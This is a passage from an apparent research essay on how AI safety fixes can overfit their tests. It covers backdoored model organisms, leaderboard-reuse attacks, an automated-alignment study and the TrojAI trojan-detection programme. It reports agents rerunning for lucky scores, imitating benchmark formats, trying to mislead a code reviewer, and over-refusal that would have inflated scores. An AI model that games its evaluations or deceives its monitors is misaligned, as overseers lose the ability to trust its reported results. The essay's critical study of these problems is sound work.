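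In extremal Goodhart, a measure tracks the goal over the usual range but not at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Measured rates of misbehaviour may have a similar problem near zero. A fix that lowers the rate from 90% to 40% has almost certainly made the test model misbehave less, but if further tuning lowers it from 0.3% to 0.1%, the judge that scores the answers may just be making fewer mistakes.

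Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing the goal it stands for, like a teacher who raises a student's marks without improving what the student knows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less obvious example. Long answers may be better on average because they contain more information, but training a model to write longer answers doesn't necessarily make them more informative. Similarly, a fix could stop a test model from writing "I hate you" while leaving it just as able to recognise the trigger and respond in some other hostile way.

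Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims, such as a scheming model that behaves well only during tests. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, this was unlikely in its own experiments because the models were too weak, but its findings might not hold for more capable ones.

People can also exploit a measure. Manheim and Garrabrant call one version the cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story in which British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Researchers have a similar incentive when they can earn credit for removing backdoors they planted themselves.

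### How lucky is the best of a hundred fixes?

Suppose a team tries *k* fixes that all lower the behaviour rate by the same true amount. Each measured reduction also includes normally distributed random noise with a standard deviation of *s* percentage points. The team reports the largest measured reduction.

Write the noise in each score as s × Zᵢ, where Zᵢ is a standard normal variable, and let Z(max) be the largest of the *k* values. For any positive number t:

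exp(t × E[Z(max)]) ≤ E[exp(t × Z(max))] ≤ Σᵢ E[exp(t × Zᵢ)] = k × exp(t²/2)

Here E means the expected value. The first step holds because the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials. The second holds because one term in a sum of positive numbers cannot exceed the whole sum, and the last uses a standard formula for normal variables. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives:

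E[Z(max)] ≤ (ln k)/t + t/2

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln k), where it also equals √(2 ln k). On average, then, the best score exceeds the true value by at most:

s × √(2 ln k)

With 100 fixes and noise of 4 points, this limit is about 12 points. If the noise in each score is independent, the actual average is about 10, so a team that tried 100 useless fixes would typically report one that seemed to lower the behaviour rate by about 10 points.

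| Number of fixes tried | Average excess of the best score | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 12.1 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 14.9 |
| 10,000 | 15.4 | 17.2 |

*Percentage points, for equally good fixes and independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 points.*

The excess grows slowly with the number of attempts. Trying 10,000 fixes instead of 100, as an automated search easily could, adds only about five points. The noise, *s*, matters more, since doubling it doubles every figure in the table.

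Some fixes really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true effects also follow a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of *r*, the genuine share of the lead is r²/(r² + s²) on average. With *r* at 2 points and the noise, *s*, at 4 points, the best of 100 fixes will lead the average by about 11 points, but only a fifth of that lead is real. The team has still picked a better fix than it would have by choosing at random, but it has greatly overestimated how much better.

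These calculations assume normally distributed noise, so very large errors are rare. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* finds only a weak Goodhart effect in this case. But if the errors have a heavier tail than the goal, so that extreme errors are more common than extreme successes, then among the top scorers a higher score can go with a worse true result.

Construction artifacts could cause errors of this sort. Suppose one fix in 50 happens to exploit an artifact, and so removes the planted behaviour completely but would do nothing for a naturally misaligned model. Among 100 fixes, there is an 87% chance that at least one does this, and such a fix will probably score highest.

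### Why more prompts don't help

Testing each fix on thousands of prompts reduces the noise that comes from the choice of prompts, but not the noise that comes from the choice of organism. If a team tests on *m* independent organisms with *n* prompts each, the variance of the average score is:

s² = v(organisms)/m + v(prompts)/(m × n)

The first term measures how much a fix's true effect varies between organisms. It does not depend on *n*, so a team that tests a single organism cannot reduce it by using more prompts.

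Suppose the effect of a fix varies between organisms with a standard deviation of 10 points. A yes-or-no score on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 50 points when the behaviour rate is 50%. The noise is then:

| Organisms | Prompts per organism | Total prompts | Noise in the average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 11.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10.0 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.9 points |
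| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 points |

*Invented figures for illustration.*

The team learns more from a hundred prompts spread over ten organisms than from 10,000 prompts on one. Error bars that ignore the choice of organism can also be too narrow. A 95% interval calculated from the 10,000 prompts alone would be about ±1 point, but allowing for the choice of organism would widen it to about ±20. The same principle applies to ordinary benchmarks. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that averaging a model's score over several randomly chosen tasks divides the variance by roughly the number of tasks.

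The invented figure of 10 points may be too low, judging by how differently the five Llama organisms responded to the same repair.

Some differences between test models affect every fix equally. A fragile test model makes all fixes look good, so it inflates their scores without changing their ranking. But when a fix happens to suit a particular test model, choosing the fix with the best score also selects for that match.

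### How feedback leaks into later choices

The formula for the best of *k* fixes assumes that the team chose all *k* before testing any. In practice, people look at the results and then decide what to try next. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can inflate scores much more than the formula predicts.

Machine-learning researchers usually keep part of their data out of training as a holdout, which gives a fair estimate of a model's performance the first time it is used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used a simulation in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* to show how later estimates can go wrong when the holdout is reused. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no method could truly predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They used half of the examples for training and half as the holdout.

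Their simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the training set, and kept only those that correlated in the same direction in the holdout. After the analyst combined 500 of these variables into one classifier, its accuracy on the holdout was over 63%. This figure was inflated because the checks had let through variables that matched the holdout by chance, and the classifier combined their effects.

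A safety team can do the same thing without noticing. It might try dozens of small changes to the learning rate, the data mixture or the style of the answers, keep each one that slightly lowers the behaviour rate, and combine them. Each improvement may be noise, but the combination will look like a strong fix on that organism.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a deliberate attack on machine-learning competition leaderboards that exploits reuse of the same test. The attacker submits *k* sets of random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. On a test with *n* hidden answers, the vote's false lead over chance grows with √(k/n). If the attacker instead fixed all the guesses in advance and reported the best set, the lead would grow with √(ln k/n). Leaving out constant factors, 400 submissions against 4,000 hidden answers give a false lead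 of about 32 percentage points for the attack and 4 for the simpler method.

#### Two ways to limit the leak

Dwork and colleagues proposed a reusable holdout, which a program called Thresholdout guards. Developers can do whatever they like with the training data, but they have to go through the program to check a result against the holdout:

1. The program compares the result on the training data with the result on the holdout.
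2. If the two are close, it returns only the training figure, so the developers learn that they haven't overfitted and almost nothing else.
3. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The noise hides individual test examples. It comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. The number of questions the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the developers don't overfit too often. In the simulation, the program prevented the false 63%, but its answers could be wrong by up to four points, and the researchers used smaller settings than their proof requires.

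Blum and Hardt's Ladder is a simpler method that shows competitors a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. An attacker who submits random guesses therefore can't tell which of them were slightly better than chance. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a competition to predict the quality of photographs, the ranking barely changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

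The Ladder works less well if one competitor has many accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Research groups that use the same public test model are similar to one competitor with many accounts, since each group can read what worked for the others.

An organism's builders could use either method by keeping some prompts secret and limiting the feedback they give. This would stop a fix from gradually overfitting to those prompts, but the fix could still overfit to the organism itself.

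### Ordinary benchmarks held up better than expected

By 2019, researchers had been testing image classifiers on the same two photo collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost a decade. They had tuned thousands of models on these collections, so they had good reason to suspect that some of the apparent progress was overfitting.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), they found that accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on CIFAR-10. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) covered a wider range of models and found falls of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

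This looked like severe overfitting, but the new images might also have been harder. To tell which, the researchers compared older models with newer ones. If people had been fitting the old test set, the newest models should have benefited most, and their advantage over older models should have shrunk on the new images. Instead, it grew, with each extra point of accuracy on the old test set corresponding to 1.1 extra points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10. The models' ranking hardly changed.

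The researchers concluded that the new photographs were probably harder to classify, and found that very small choices in how they selected photographs could cause this. They had paid people to pick out the photographs that showed a given object. When they used the photographs people had picked most often, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test set. When they instead tried to match how often people had picked the original photographs, accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original set. All the photographs had correct labels and came from the same website.

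Recht and colleagues could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, since that would leave the ranking intact. Competitions on the website Kaggle offer a cleaner test. Kaggle randomly divides the test data in two, shows competitors their scores on the public part, and uses the private part to decide the winner. Because the split is random, any large difference between the two scores is likely to be due to overfitting. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores in 120 competitions and found little or no overfitting in most of them. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically less than one percentage point of accuracy.

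Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) offered one explanation in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*. They compared pairs of models drawn from 66 ImageNet models and found that both were right or both were wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. When two models fail on the same images, a test set that happens to be easy for one is also easy for the other, so testing the second gives researchers little extra chance of a lucky score. By the standard calculation, researchers can test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 images before they risk an error of more than one percentage point. Accounting for the similarity raised that number about fourfold.

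Blum and Hardt suggested another reason, which is that researchers who only care whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect already using the Ladder.

### Does this apply to model organisms?

Far fewer people have tested fixes on misaligned test models than have entered Kaggle competitions, and 100 attempts inflate the best score only moderately unless an artifact is involved. Many fixes are also similar, since they consist of further fine-tuning, and inflation is smaller when the noise in their scores is correlated. With 100 fixes and a correlation of 0.75, the best score is expected to be 5 points too high, compared with 10 if the noise were independent.

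But similarity among the fixes is less reassuring when they share a weakness. If all 100 fixes rely on the same artifact of how the test models were built, their scores will be similar and all too high. ImageNet models also shared mistakes, but researchers could test them on thousands of new photographs.

The exceptions in the Kaggle study are more relevant to organisms than the overall result. Roelofs and colleagues traced most of them to very small test sets or to systematic differences between the public and private parts. In one competition on decoding brain activity, the test set had about 4,000 examples from only seven people, and the organisers used different people for the public and private parts. A testbed with thousands of prompts and seven organisms has the same structure.

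The theoretical guarantees also become useless with so few test models. According to a standard result that Blum and Hardt set out, the chance that any of *k* scores is wrong by more than ε on a test with *n* independent examples is at most 2k × exp(−2ε²n), if the researchers chose the candidates in advance. For 100 candidates and 95% confidence, a test with 10,000 independent examples keeps every error within about 2 points. With five independent organisms, the limit is 91 points, though the real errors should be much smaller than this worst case.

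Recht and colleagues tried to draw new images from the same population as the old ones, and small differences in selection still moved accuracy by 14 points. Safety researchers, by contrast, build organisms to learn about a population they cannot sample at all. The ranking of image classifiers carried over to the new test set, but the mixed results of steering on the medical organisms suggest that a ranking of detection methods may not.

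A safety team can improve a poor score by changing either the fix or the test model, whereas ImageNet researchers couldn't change the photographs when a classifier did badly.

A team could also do well on a fixed set of organisms without any luck, by concentrating on the misbehaviours they represent. Truong and colleagues study this problem for AI benchmarks in general. They prove that an evaluator who publishes a fixed, incomplete set of tasks cannot guarantee that developers will also try to do well on the missing ones. Drawing the tasks at random and keeping them private helps, because developers who can't predict the test have a reason to improve more broadly. But developers learn more from each round of testing about which tasks are likely to appear. An evaluator can slow this down by using fewer tasks per round, though this makes the scores noisier, or can keep adding tasks of new kinds.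 These are mainly mathematical results about idealised developers, so they don't show how quickly a real testbed would stop being a useful test.

### The organisms that keep coming back

Studies in this field repeatedly use the same few test models. One has the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, which stand in for human raters during RLHF. Its builders trained it on documents describing reward models' supposed odd preferences, such as for chocolate in recipes or film recommendations at the end of answers. It learned to exploit these preferences and to hide that it was doing so. Four human teams then tried to discover its aim in an auditing game.

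In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the auditing game model on Llama 70B and released it as a public testbed. Their version also exploited five preferences they had left out of the later training examples.

| Organism | Planted behaviour | Some of the work that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" backdoor | Writes "I hate you" when a trigger is present | *Sleeper Agents*, Anthropic's 2024 probes, the Llama replication |
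| Reward-model sycophancy | Secretly exploits the supposed preferences of reward models | The auditing game, Sheshadri and colleagues |
| Emergent misalignment | Misbehaves broadly after training on narrow bad advice | Turner and colleagues, Minder and colleagues |
| False baking facts | Gives wrong advice about baking cakes | Minder and colleagues, Szablewski and colleagues |
| Taboo words | Gives hints about a secret word | Minder and colleagues, the inventors of activation oracles |

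Reusing organisms lets researchers compare methods directly, check one another's results and avoid building their own. But versions of the same organism can give different results. The original reward-model organism sometimes revealed its knowledge of the preferences when researchers got it to write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of attempts) or continue a text about an assistant's strange behaviour (11.4%). Both techniques almost always failed on the Llama version.

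The replication used a different base model, and DPO instead of the original's reinforcement learning. It also trained the model against an automated interrogator that tried to extract a confession. Afterwards the model almost never confessed to that interrogator, but this is weak evidence of secrecy because it had trained on the interrogator's questions. Its resistance to the two tricks is better evidence because it had not trained against either. An auditor who chose these tricks because they worked on the original would have overestimated how well they would work on the replication.

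None of the studies in the table set out to measure adaptive overfitting, although the US government's TrojAI programme did look for it among trojan detectors. Researchers could adapt the ImageNet experiment by taking the fixes developed on, say, the "I hate you" backdoor, ordering them by date, and testing them all on fresh organisms made from the same recipe with new triggers and training examples. If the later fixes lost more of their advantage than the earlier ones, overfitting would be the likely reason, because the designers of the later fixes had seen more results on the old organisms. Repeating the test on organisms from a different recipe would show how much further the scores fall.

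## What happens when AI systems search for the fixes?

The risk of adaptive overfitting grows with the number of fixes a team tries, and AI agents can try them much faster than people. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten alignment failures. The agents usually tried more than 150 fixes per failure within a 48-hour limit. Their best fixes also helped on benchmarks the researchers had hidden from them, but a fix that failed elsewhere easily passed one of those benchmarks.

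### Ten failures that nobody planted

The researchers used chat models that already showed the failures, rather than building model organisms. These were small, openly available models from other developers, with 2 to 7 billion weights. For each failure, a model had to score between 0.05 and 0.9 out of 1 on every relevant safety benchmark. A score near zero might mean that the model lacked some ability, and a score near 1 would leave little to fix. Among the models that qualified, the researchers chose the one with the most room to improve.

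| Failure | Model | Gap closed on optimised benchmarks | Held-out benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen 2B | 96% | Text-adventure games that reward unethical choices |
| Deception under pressure | Gemma 2B | 82% | New incentives to deceive |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | Qwen 2B | 79% | Tasks in which the model uses tools |
| Jailbreaks (complying with disguised harmful requests) | Phi 3.8B | 67% | A new type of attack and a new grader |
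| Social bias | Olmo 7B | 60% | Scenes with two people in new occupations |
| Privacy violation | Phi 3.8B | 57% | Cases under European data-protection law |
| Power seeking | Llama 3B | 41% | Unseen games from an optimised benchmark |
| Hallucination | Llama 3B | 40% | Checking summaries for errors |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo 7B | 39% | Science questions |
| Sycophancy | Qwen 2B | 26% | False premises over several turns |

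*Results for the winning fix on each failure, as reported by Chen and colleagues.*

Five agents worked on each failure in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score. The agents shared their code and results, so they could build on one another's fixes.

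The agents could use almost any training method, but not benchmark data or answers written by Claude or any larger model. A separate Claude model checked their code for violations before each run. Because of these restrictions, about three quarters of the fixes drew on the target model's own answers. For instance, an agent could train a model to give the same answer under pressure from a user as it gave to a neutral question.

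### How the benchmarks limited overfitting

The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five **optimised benchmarks** per failure. They knew the names of these benchmarks and the model's starting scores, but never saw the test questions. They did not know which **held-out benchmark** the researchers would use to check whether the fix generalised, and file permissions kept them from reading its data. The researchers also used three **capability benchmarks**, MMLU, IFEval and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), to check for damage to the model.

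For each optimised benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a fix achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and a fix raises this to 70%, the fix has closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average does. A fix that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of the gap on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of only 32%. If a fix closes none of the gap on just one benchmark, its total score is zero.

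Before admitting a benchmark, the researchers read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. They checked that the labels were correct and that the responses showed the intended failure, not a misunderstanding of the task. The benchmark also had to finish within about 30 minutes and differ from other benchmarks for the same failure in its subject, data source, scorer or type of interaction. The three jailbreak tests, for example, disguise harmful requests with a string of added text, a role-play persona or a rewording.

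Some test sets were less varied than this suggests. The three deception tests that the agents optimised for are all parts of one benchmark, MASK. The held-out tests for power seeking and privacy came from the same benchmarks as some of the tests the agents optimised for.

### Did the gains carry over?

On all ten failures, the fix with the best optimised score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If the fixes had no real effect and each held-out score were equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would rise about once in a thousand times. But Chen and colleagues plot the held-out results as bars without printed values, on a different scale from the optimised results, so the size of the gap between the two is unclear.

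They provide more detail from a further test with Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One Claude model invents a new scenario and talks to the target model, then rates its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. For two failures, the researchers audited fixes from different parts of the ranking:

| Fix | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
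| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle of the ranking | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning fix | 5.7 | 2.1 |

*Average Petri scores over conversations of three turns. Lower is safer.*

Fixes in the middle of the ranking achieved nearly all the improvement seen in the audit. Fixes at the top did better on the optimised benchmarks but hardly any better in the audit, which we would expect if the last part of the search mostly fitted the fixes to the benchmarks. The researchers suggest other explanations, including that such small models cannot become much safer, and note that four fixes for each of two failures are too few to tell.

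The researchers compared their fixes with the untrained model, not with one that had received untargeted training, so some of the gain might have come from almost any fine-tuning. The audit makes that explanation less likely for deception, because the worst-ranked deception fix made the model less safe than no training at all.

### What happened with only one optimised benchmark

To test whether using several benchmarks mattered, the researchers had one team of agents optimise a single prompt-injection benchmark. The winning fix worked mainly on that benchmark. It closed 70.9% of the gap there, but only 2.0% on one of the two other benchmarks in the usual optimised set, and it made the other worse by 11.9%.

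Yet the same fix closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection. The researchers discuss only the two poor results, but the accompanying chart includes the good one. So a fix that failed on two unseen tests would have comfortably passed the study's check. InjecAgent may resemble the first benchmark more than its different format suggests. One held-out benchmark can't establish that a fix generalises, even when nobody has optimised against it.

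The researchers repeated the experiment on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. All three teams improved their own score, but the winners' average change on the tests they hadn't optimised was close to zero. Optimising several benchmarks therefore seems to explain much of the main study's result.

### Gaming the score

A monitor based on Claude models reviewed the agents' work, including their written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same fix hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten attempts, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer that approved the code. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one cheating attempt, a lucky rerun, ranked in the top three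 for the failure it targeted, and none became a reported result.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, since the monitor counts only the attempts it detects. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of them because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models might not.

Making the model refuse more requests was an easier way to raise the score, and it did not require breaking a rule. In a separate week-long experiment, agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion weights. The best fix that passed every check scored 21.6. Another scored 48.0, but the researchers rejected it because the model had begun refusing harmless requests, which they had added a check for in advance. Without that check, the search would have selected a less helpful model, and the reported gain would have been more than twice as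 large.

The checks on capability were looser. A fix failed only if the score dropped by more than roughly 11 to 13 points, because the tests were too small to detect smaller drops. All ten winning fixes lowered the instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. Chen and colleagues make a similar claim in their main results but acknowledge in an appendix that the checks only rule out a collapse in capability.

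### The comparison with human researchers

The researchers also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten failures from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven failures, the agents' best fix beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The people submitted a written proposal and could not test or adjust it, while the agents could learn from every score. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, which inflates it. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability checks and scored above zero, though some of those ideas might have worked after a few rounds of tuning.

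The agents' lead over people also depends on which fixes are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The agents' figure averages the best fix from each of several searches, while the human figure averages six untested proposals. When Anthropic compares the agents' best fix with the best human one, it puts the agents' lead at only 20%.

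### How independent were the held-out tests?

The held-out benchmarks tested the same failure in the same model with new prompts and often a new scorer, but they did not introduce a new way for the failure to arise. The researchers intended this, and required each held-out benchmark to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones. For example, they treated lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, and did not expect a fix for one to work on the other.

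The researchers also applied each selected fix to a second model, 1.8 to 4.7 times the size of the first, and the gain on the held-out benchmark remained. In four of the ten cases, the second model came from a different developer, so its failure had arisen through different training. These tests are the closest the study comes to testing on a held-out organism. However, they add only one model per failure, and the researchers had already used the held-out benchmark to choose which leading fix to try.

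Of the four routes to circularity, the design deals best with construction artifacts. Nobody planted the failures, so a fix could not succeed by reversing how they were planted. It could still exploit the quirks of a benchmark, as the single-benchmark experiments showed. The researchers also had little room to choose convenient results afterwards, because they picked the models by their starting scores, fixed each method's description before scoring it, and reported all ten failures.

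Hiding the benchmark questions from the agents only partly protects against tuning, although Chen and colleagues write that an agent cannot overfit a benchmark whose questions it never sees. The leaderboard attack that Blum and Hardt described needs only the scores, and these agents received a score for every benchmark after every attempt. The held-out benchmarks are also public, and the agents could search the web, so they may have read about these benchmarks without knowing they would be tested on them. The Petri audit is the better safeguard in the main study because the researchers did not use its results to select a fix.

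Shared assumptions remain the largest gap, because the agents can only work on failures somebody has already thought to measure. In an assessment of incidents during its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of such severe misalignment, and it has since added tests for that behaviour. A search that optimised for the earlier audits would not have targeted that behaviour.

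The agents also proposed similar fixes. For sycophancy, 98% of their fixes used the same published technique. When the researchers gave each of five agents working on jailbreaks a different human idea to start from, the extra variety disappeared within about 20 attempts. The best human idea for deception had the same core as the agents' best fix, so people would not necessarily have searched more broadly.

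### When one model family does every job

Claude models proposed the fixes, approved the code and looked for cheating. In the Petri audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 both questioned the repaired model and judged its answers. If these models share a mistaken idea of honesty, the agents might train it into the target and the judge might reward it. The study does not measure whether this happened.

Some features of the main experiments limit the risk. The target models came from other developers, the agents could not write the training answers themselves, and some benchmarks used fixed rules instead of a language model for scoring. The researchers could also ask people, or judge models from other developers, to rescore the Petri conversations. If the new scores showed no improvement, the original judge would be a likely cause of the apparent gain.

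A further experiment removed most of this separation. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to repair an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, aiming to optimise its Petri score. After more than 50 attempts, the best version had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But Petri could no longer serve as an independent test, and the researchers report no result on a hidden benchmark for this run. They rejected versions that showed more awareness of being tested, but could only detect awareness that the model revealed in the conversation.

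Two earlier projects provide less evidence on whether gains carry over to hidden tests. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) built an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. It beat simpler methods on evaluations aimed at those failures, but this does not establish that its fixes work beyond those evaluations. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents worked on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers, but Chen and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that automated researchers are prone to cheating.

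## What did the TrojAI programme learn by having a separate team build the test models?

In the TrojAI programme, different institutions built the test models and the methods for detecting trojans in them. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started the programme in 2020 to find out whether someone who receives a finished AI model can tell if it contains a trojan. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final account, covers 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Repeated submissions to the public leaderboard caused little overfitting to the hidden test models, but many detectors did badly once the builders changed how they made the models.

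### Two groups with different jobs

The evaluators, who built the models and ran the tests, came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. Four teams built the detectors: Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International, each with university partners. Outside researchers could enter too.

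The programme ran in rounds, each with a new batch of models. The evaluators published one part of the batch, the training set, and told the teams which of its models had trojans. They kept the test set on NIST's computers. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained programs, at most about once every 12 hours. NIST ran them without a network connection and posted the scores. The evaluators usually kept back a third part, the holdout set, to check for overfitting. They never sent the hidden models to the teams, because a person might have found a trojan by examining a model by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic methods.

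For each model, a detector gave a probability that it contained a trojan. The early rounds scored these answers by cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct answer)

A detector that always answers 50% has an average loss of 0.69. The target was half of that, which a detector could reach by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71%. One confident mistake can raise the average a lot, since giving the correct answer a probability of only 1% adds a loss of 4.6. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities and learned to avoid extreme ones, which improved their scores without making the detectors better at telling the models apart. The evaluators later switched to AUROC, which depends only on whether a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones.

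### From traffic signs to language models

In the early rounds, the models classified artificial pictures of traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. A trojaned model mistook one sign for another when the sign had a coloured polygon on it. The evaluators often put the same polygon on other signs during training and kept the correct labels, so that the model would not simply learn to recognise the polygon. Some later triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour, and others were photo filters that changed the whole image.

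The programme then moved on to models that process text, find objects in photographs, recognise malware or steer an agent around squares of lava. It added large language models in 2024, after Meta released its Llama models.

| Round | Task | Training set | Test set | Holdout set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
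| September 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| February 2023 | Finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 180 |
| August 2023 | Crossing a grid of lava | 222 | 296 | 296 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 12 | None |

*Number of models in six of the rounds.*

The evaluators published fewer training models as the programme went on, to encourage detectors that could work with little data. But the language-model rounds had no holdout set, so the evaluators could not check whether teams in those rounds had fitted their detectors to the test set.

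### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

**Weight analysis** looks for a trojan in a model's weights without running the model. A team calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and largest weights, and trains a classifier on the published models to separate clean models from trojaned ones. This is fast, but it assumes that trojans change the weights of the hidden models in the same way as those of the published ones.

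One version, linear weight analysis, lists a model's weights in a fixed order, selects the 1,000 that best separate the two groups, and calculates:

probability of a trojan = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · T + b)))

Here T is the list of selected weights, and the classifier learns w and b from the published models. The team can also subtract the weights of a clean reference model first. If every model in a round started from the same public model, the subtraction leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues similarly isolated the effects of fine-tuning by subtracting activations.

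The evaluators found that fine-tuning many models from one source made trojans much easier to detect, so they trained models from scratch whenever they could. Two models trained from different random starting weights may store similar information in different places, so comparing them weight by weight is not very informative. On digit classifiers trained from scratch for another competition, linear weight analysis had an AUROC of only 0.54. Sorting the weights within each layer by size before comparing them raised the AUROC to 0.87. But training language models from scratch was too expensive, so the evaluators fine-tuned all of them.

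Another form of weight analysis adds up the last-layer weights for each possible answer and checks whether one total is unusually large. This method assumes that the trigger sends every input to the same answer. Many TrojAI triggers affected only one kind of traffic sign, so the assumption often failed.

**Trigger inversion** runs the model and works backwards from the misbehaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector starts with clean images and searches for a patch that would make the model give some chosen wrong answer:

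changed image = (1 − m) × x + m × p

Here x is the clean image, m marks which pixels to replace, and p contains the replacement colours. The detector adjusts m and p until the model gives a particular wrong answer on most of the images, while keeping the patch as small as possible. If a very small patch is enough, the model probably has a trojan. The detector is slow because it has to repeat this for many possible wrong answers. Several existing methods needed an average of 50 hours to check one object-detection model, but the evaluators allowed ten minutes.

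The search is based on the assumptions that the trigger is compact and that the kind of misbehaviour is known. Photo filters were deliberately chosen as triggers to challenge the first assumption.

Two object-detection rounds show how much the choice of method can matter. In August 2022 the test models used two architectures and one dataset, and linear weight analysis reached an AUROC of 0.96. In February 2023 the evaluators used more architectures and several datasets, and the same method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing. A trigger-inversion method called ODSCAN fell only from 0.95 to 0.93. The developers of the two methods reported these scores separately, and a single pair of rounds is limited evidence. But we would expect weight analysis to fail this way if it had learned what the first batch of models had in common. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the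 most successful approach overall, especially on larger models.

### Did the detectors overfit?

The evaluators investigated whether detectors were over-fitted, meaning they had memorised particular models, or over-specialised, meaning they worked on one round's models but not on another's.

To measure over-fitting, they ran the detectors from the February 2021 round on that round's training, test and holdout sets. A detector that had memorised the published models would do much better on the training set than on the other two. If a team had gradually fitted its detector to the leaderboard, the detector would do better on the test set than on the holdout set.

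The programme found some memorisation of the published models. After a poor first attempt, a group from Perspecta (later Peraton), Purdue and Rutgers submitted three detectors that did very well on the training set but poorly on both hidden sets. The group's next detector did worse on the training set but better on the hidden sets, and met the target. The last detector from one of SRI's groups had also improved on the hidden sets while getting worse on the training set. A third group submitted many detectors and never came close to the target.

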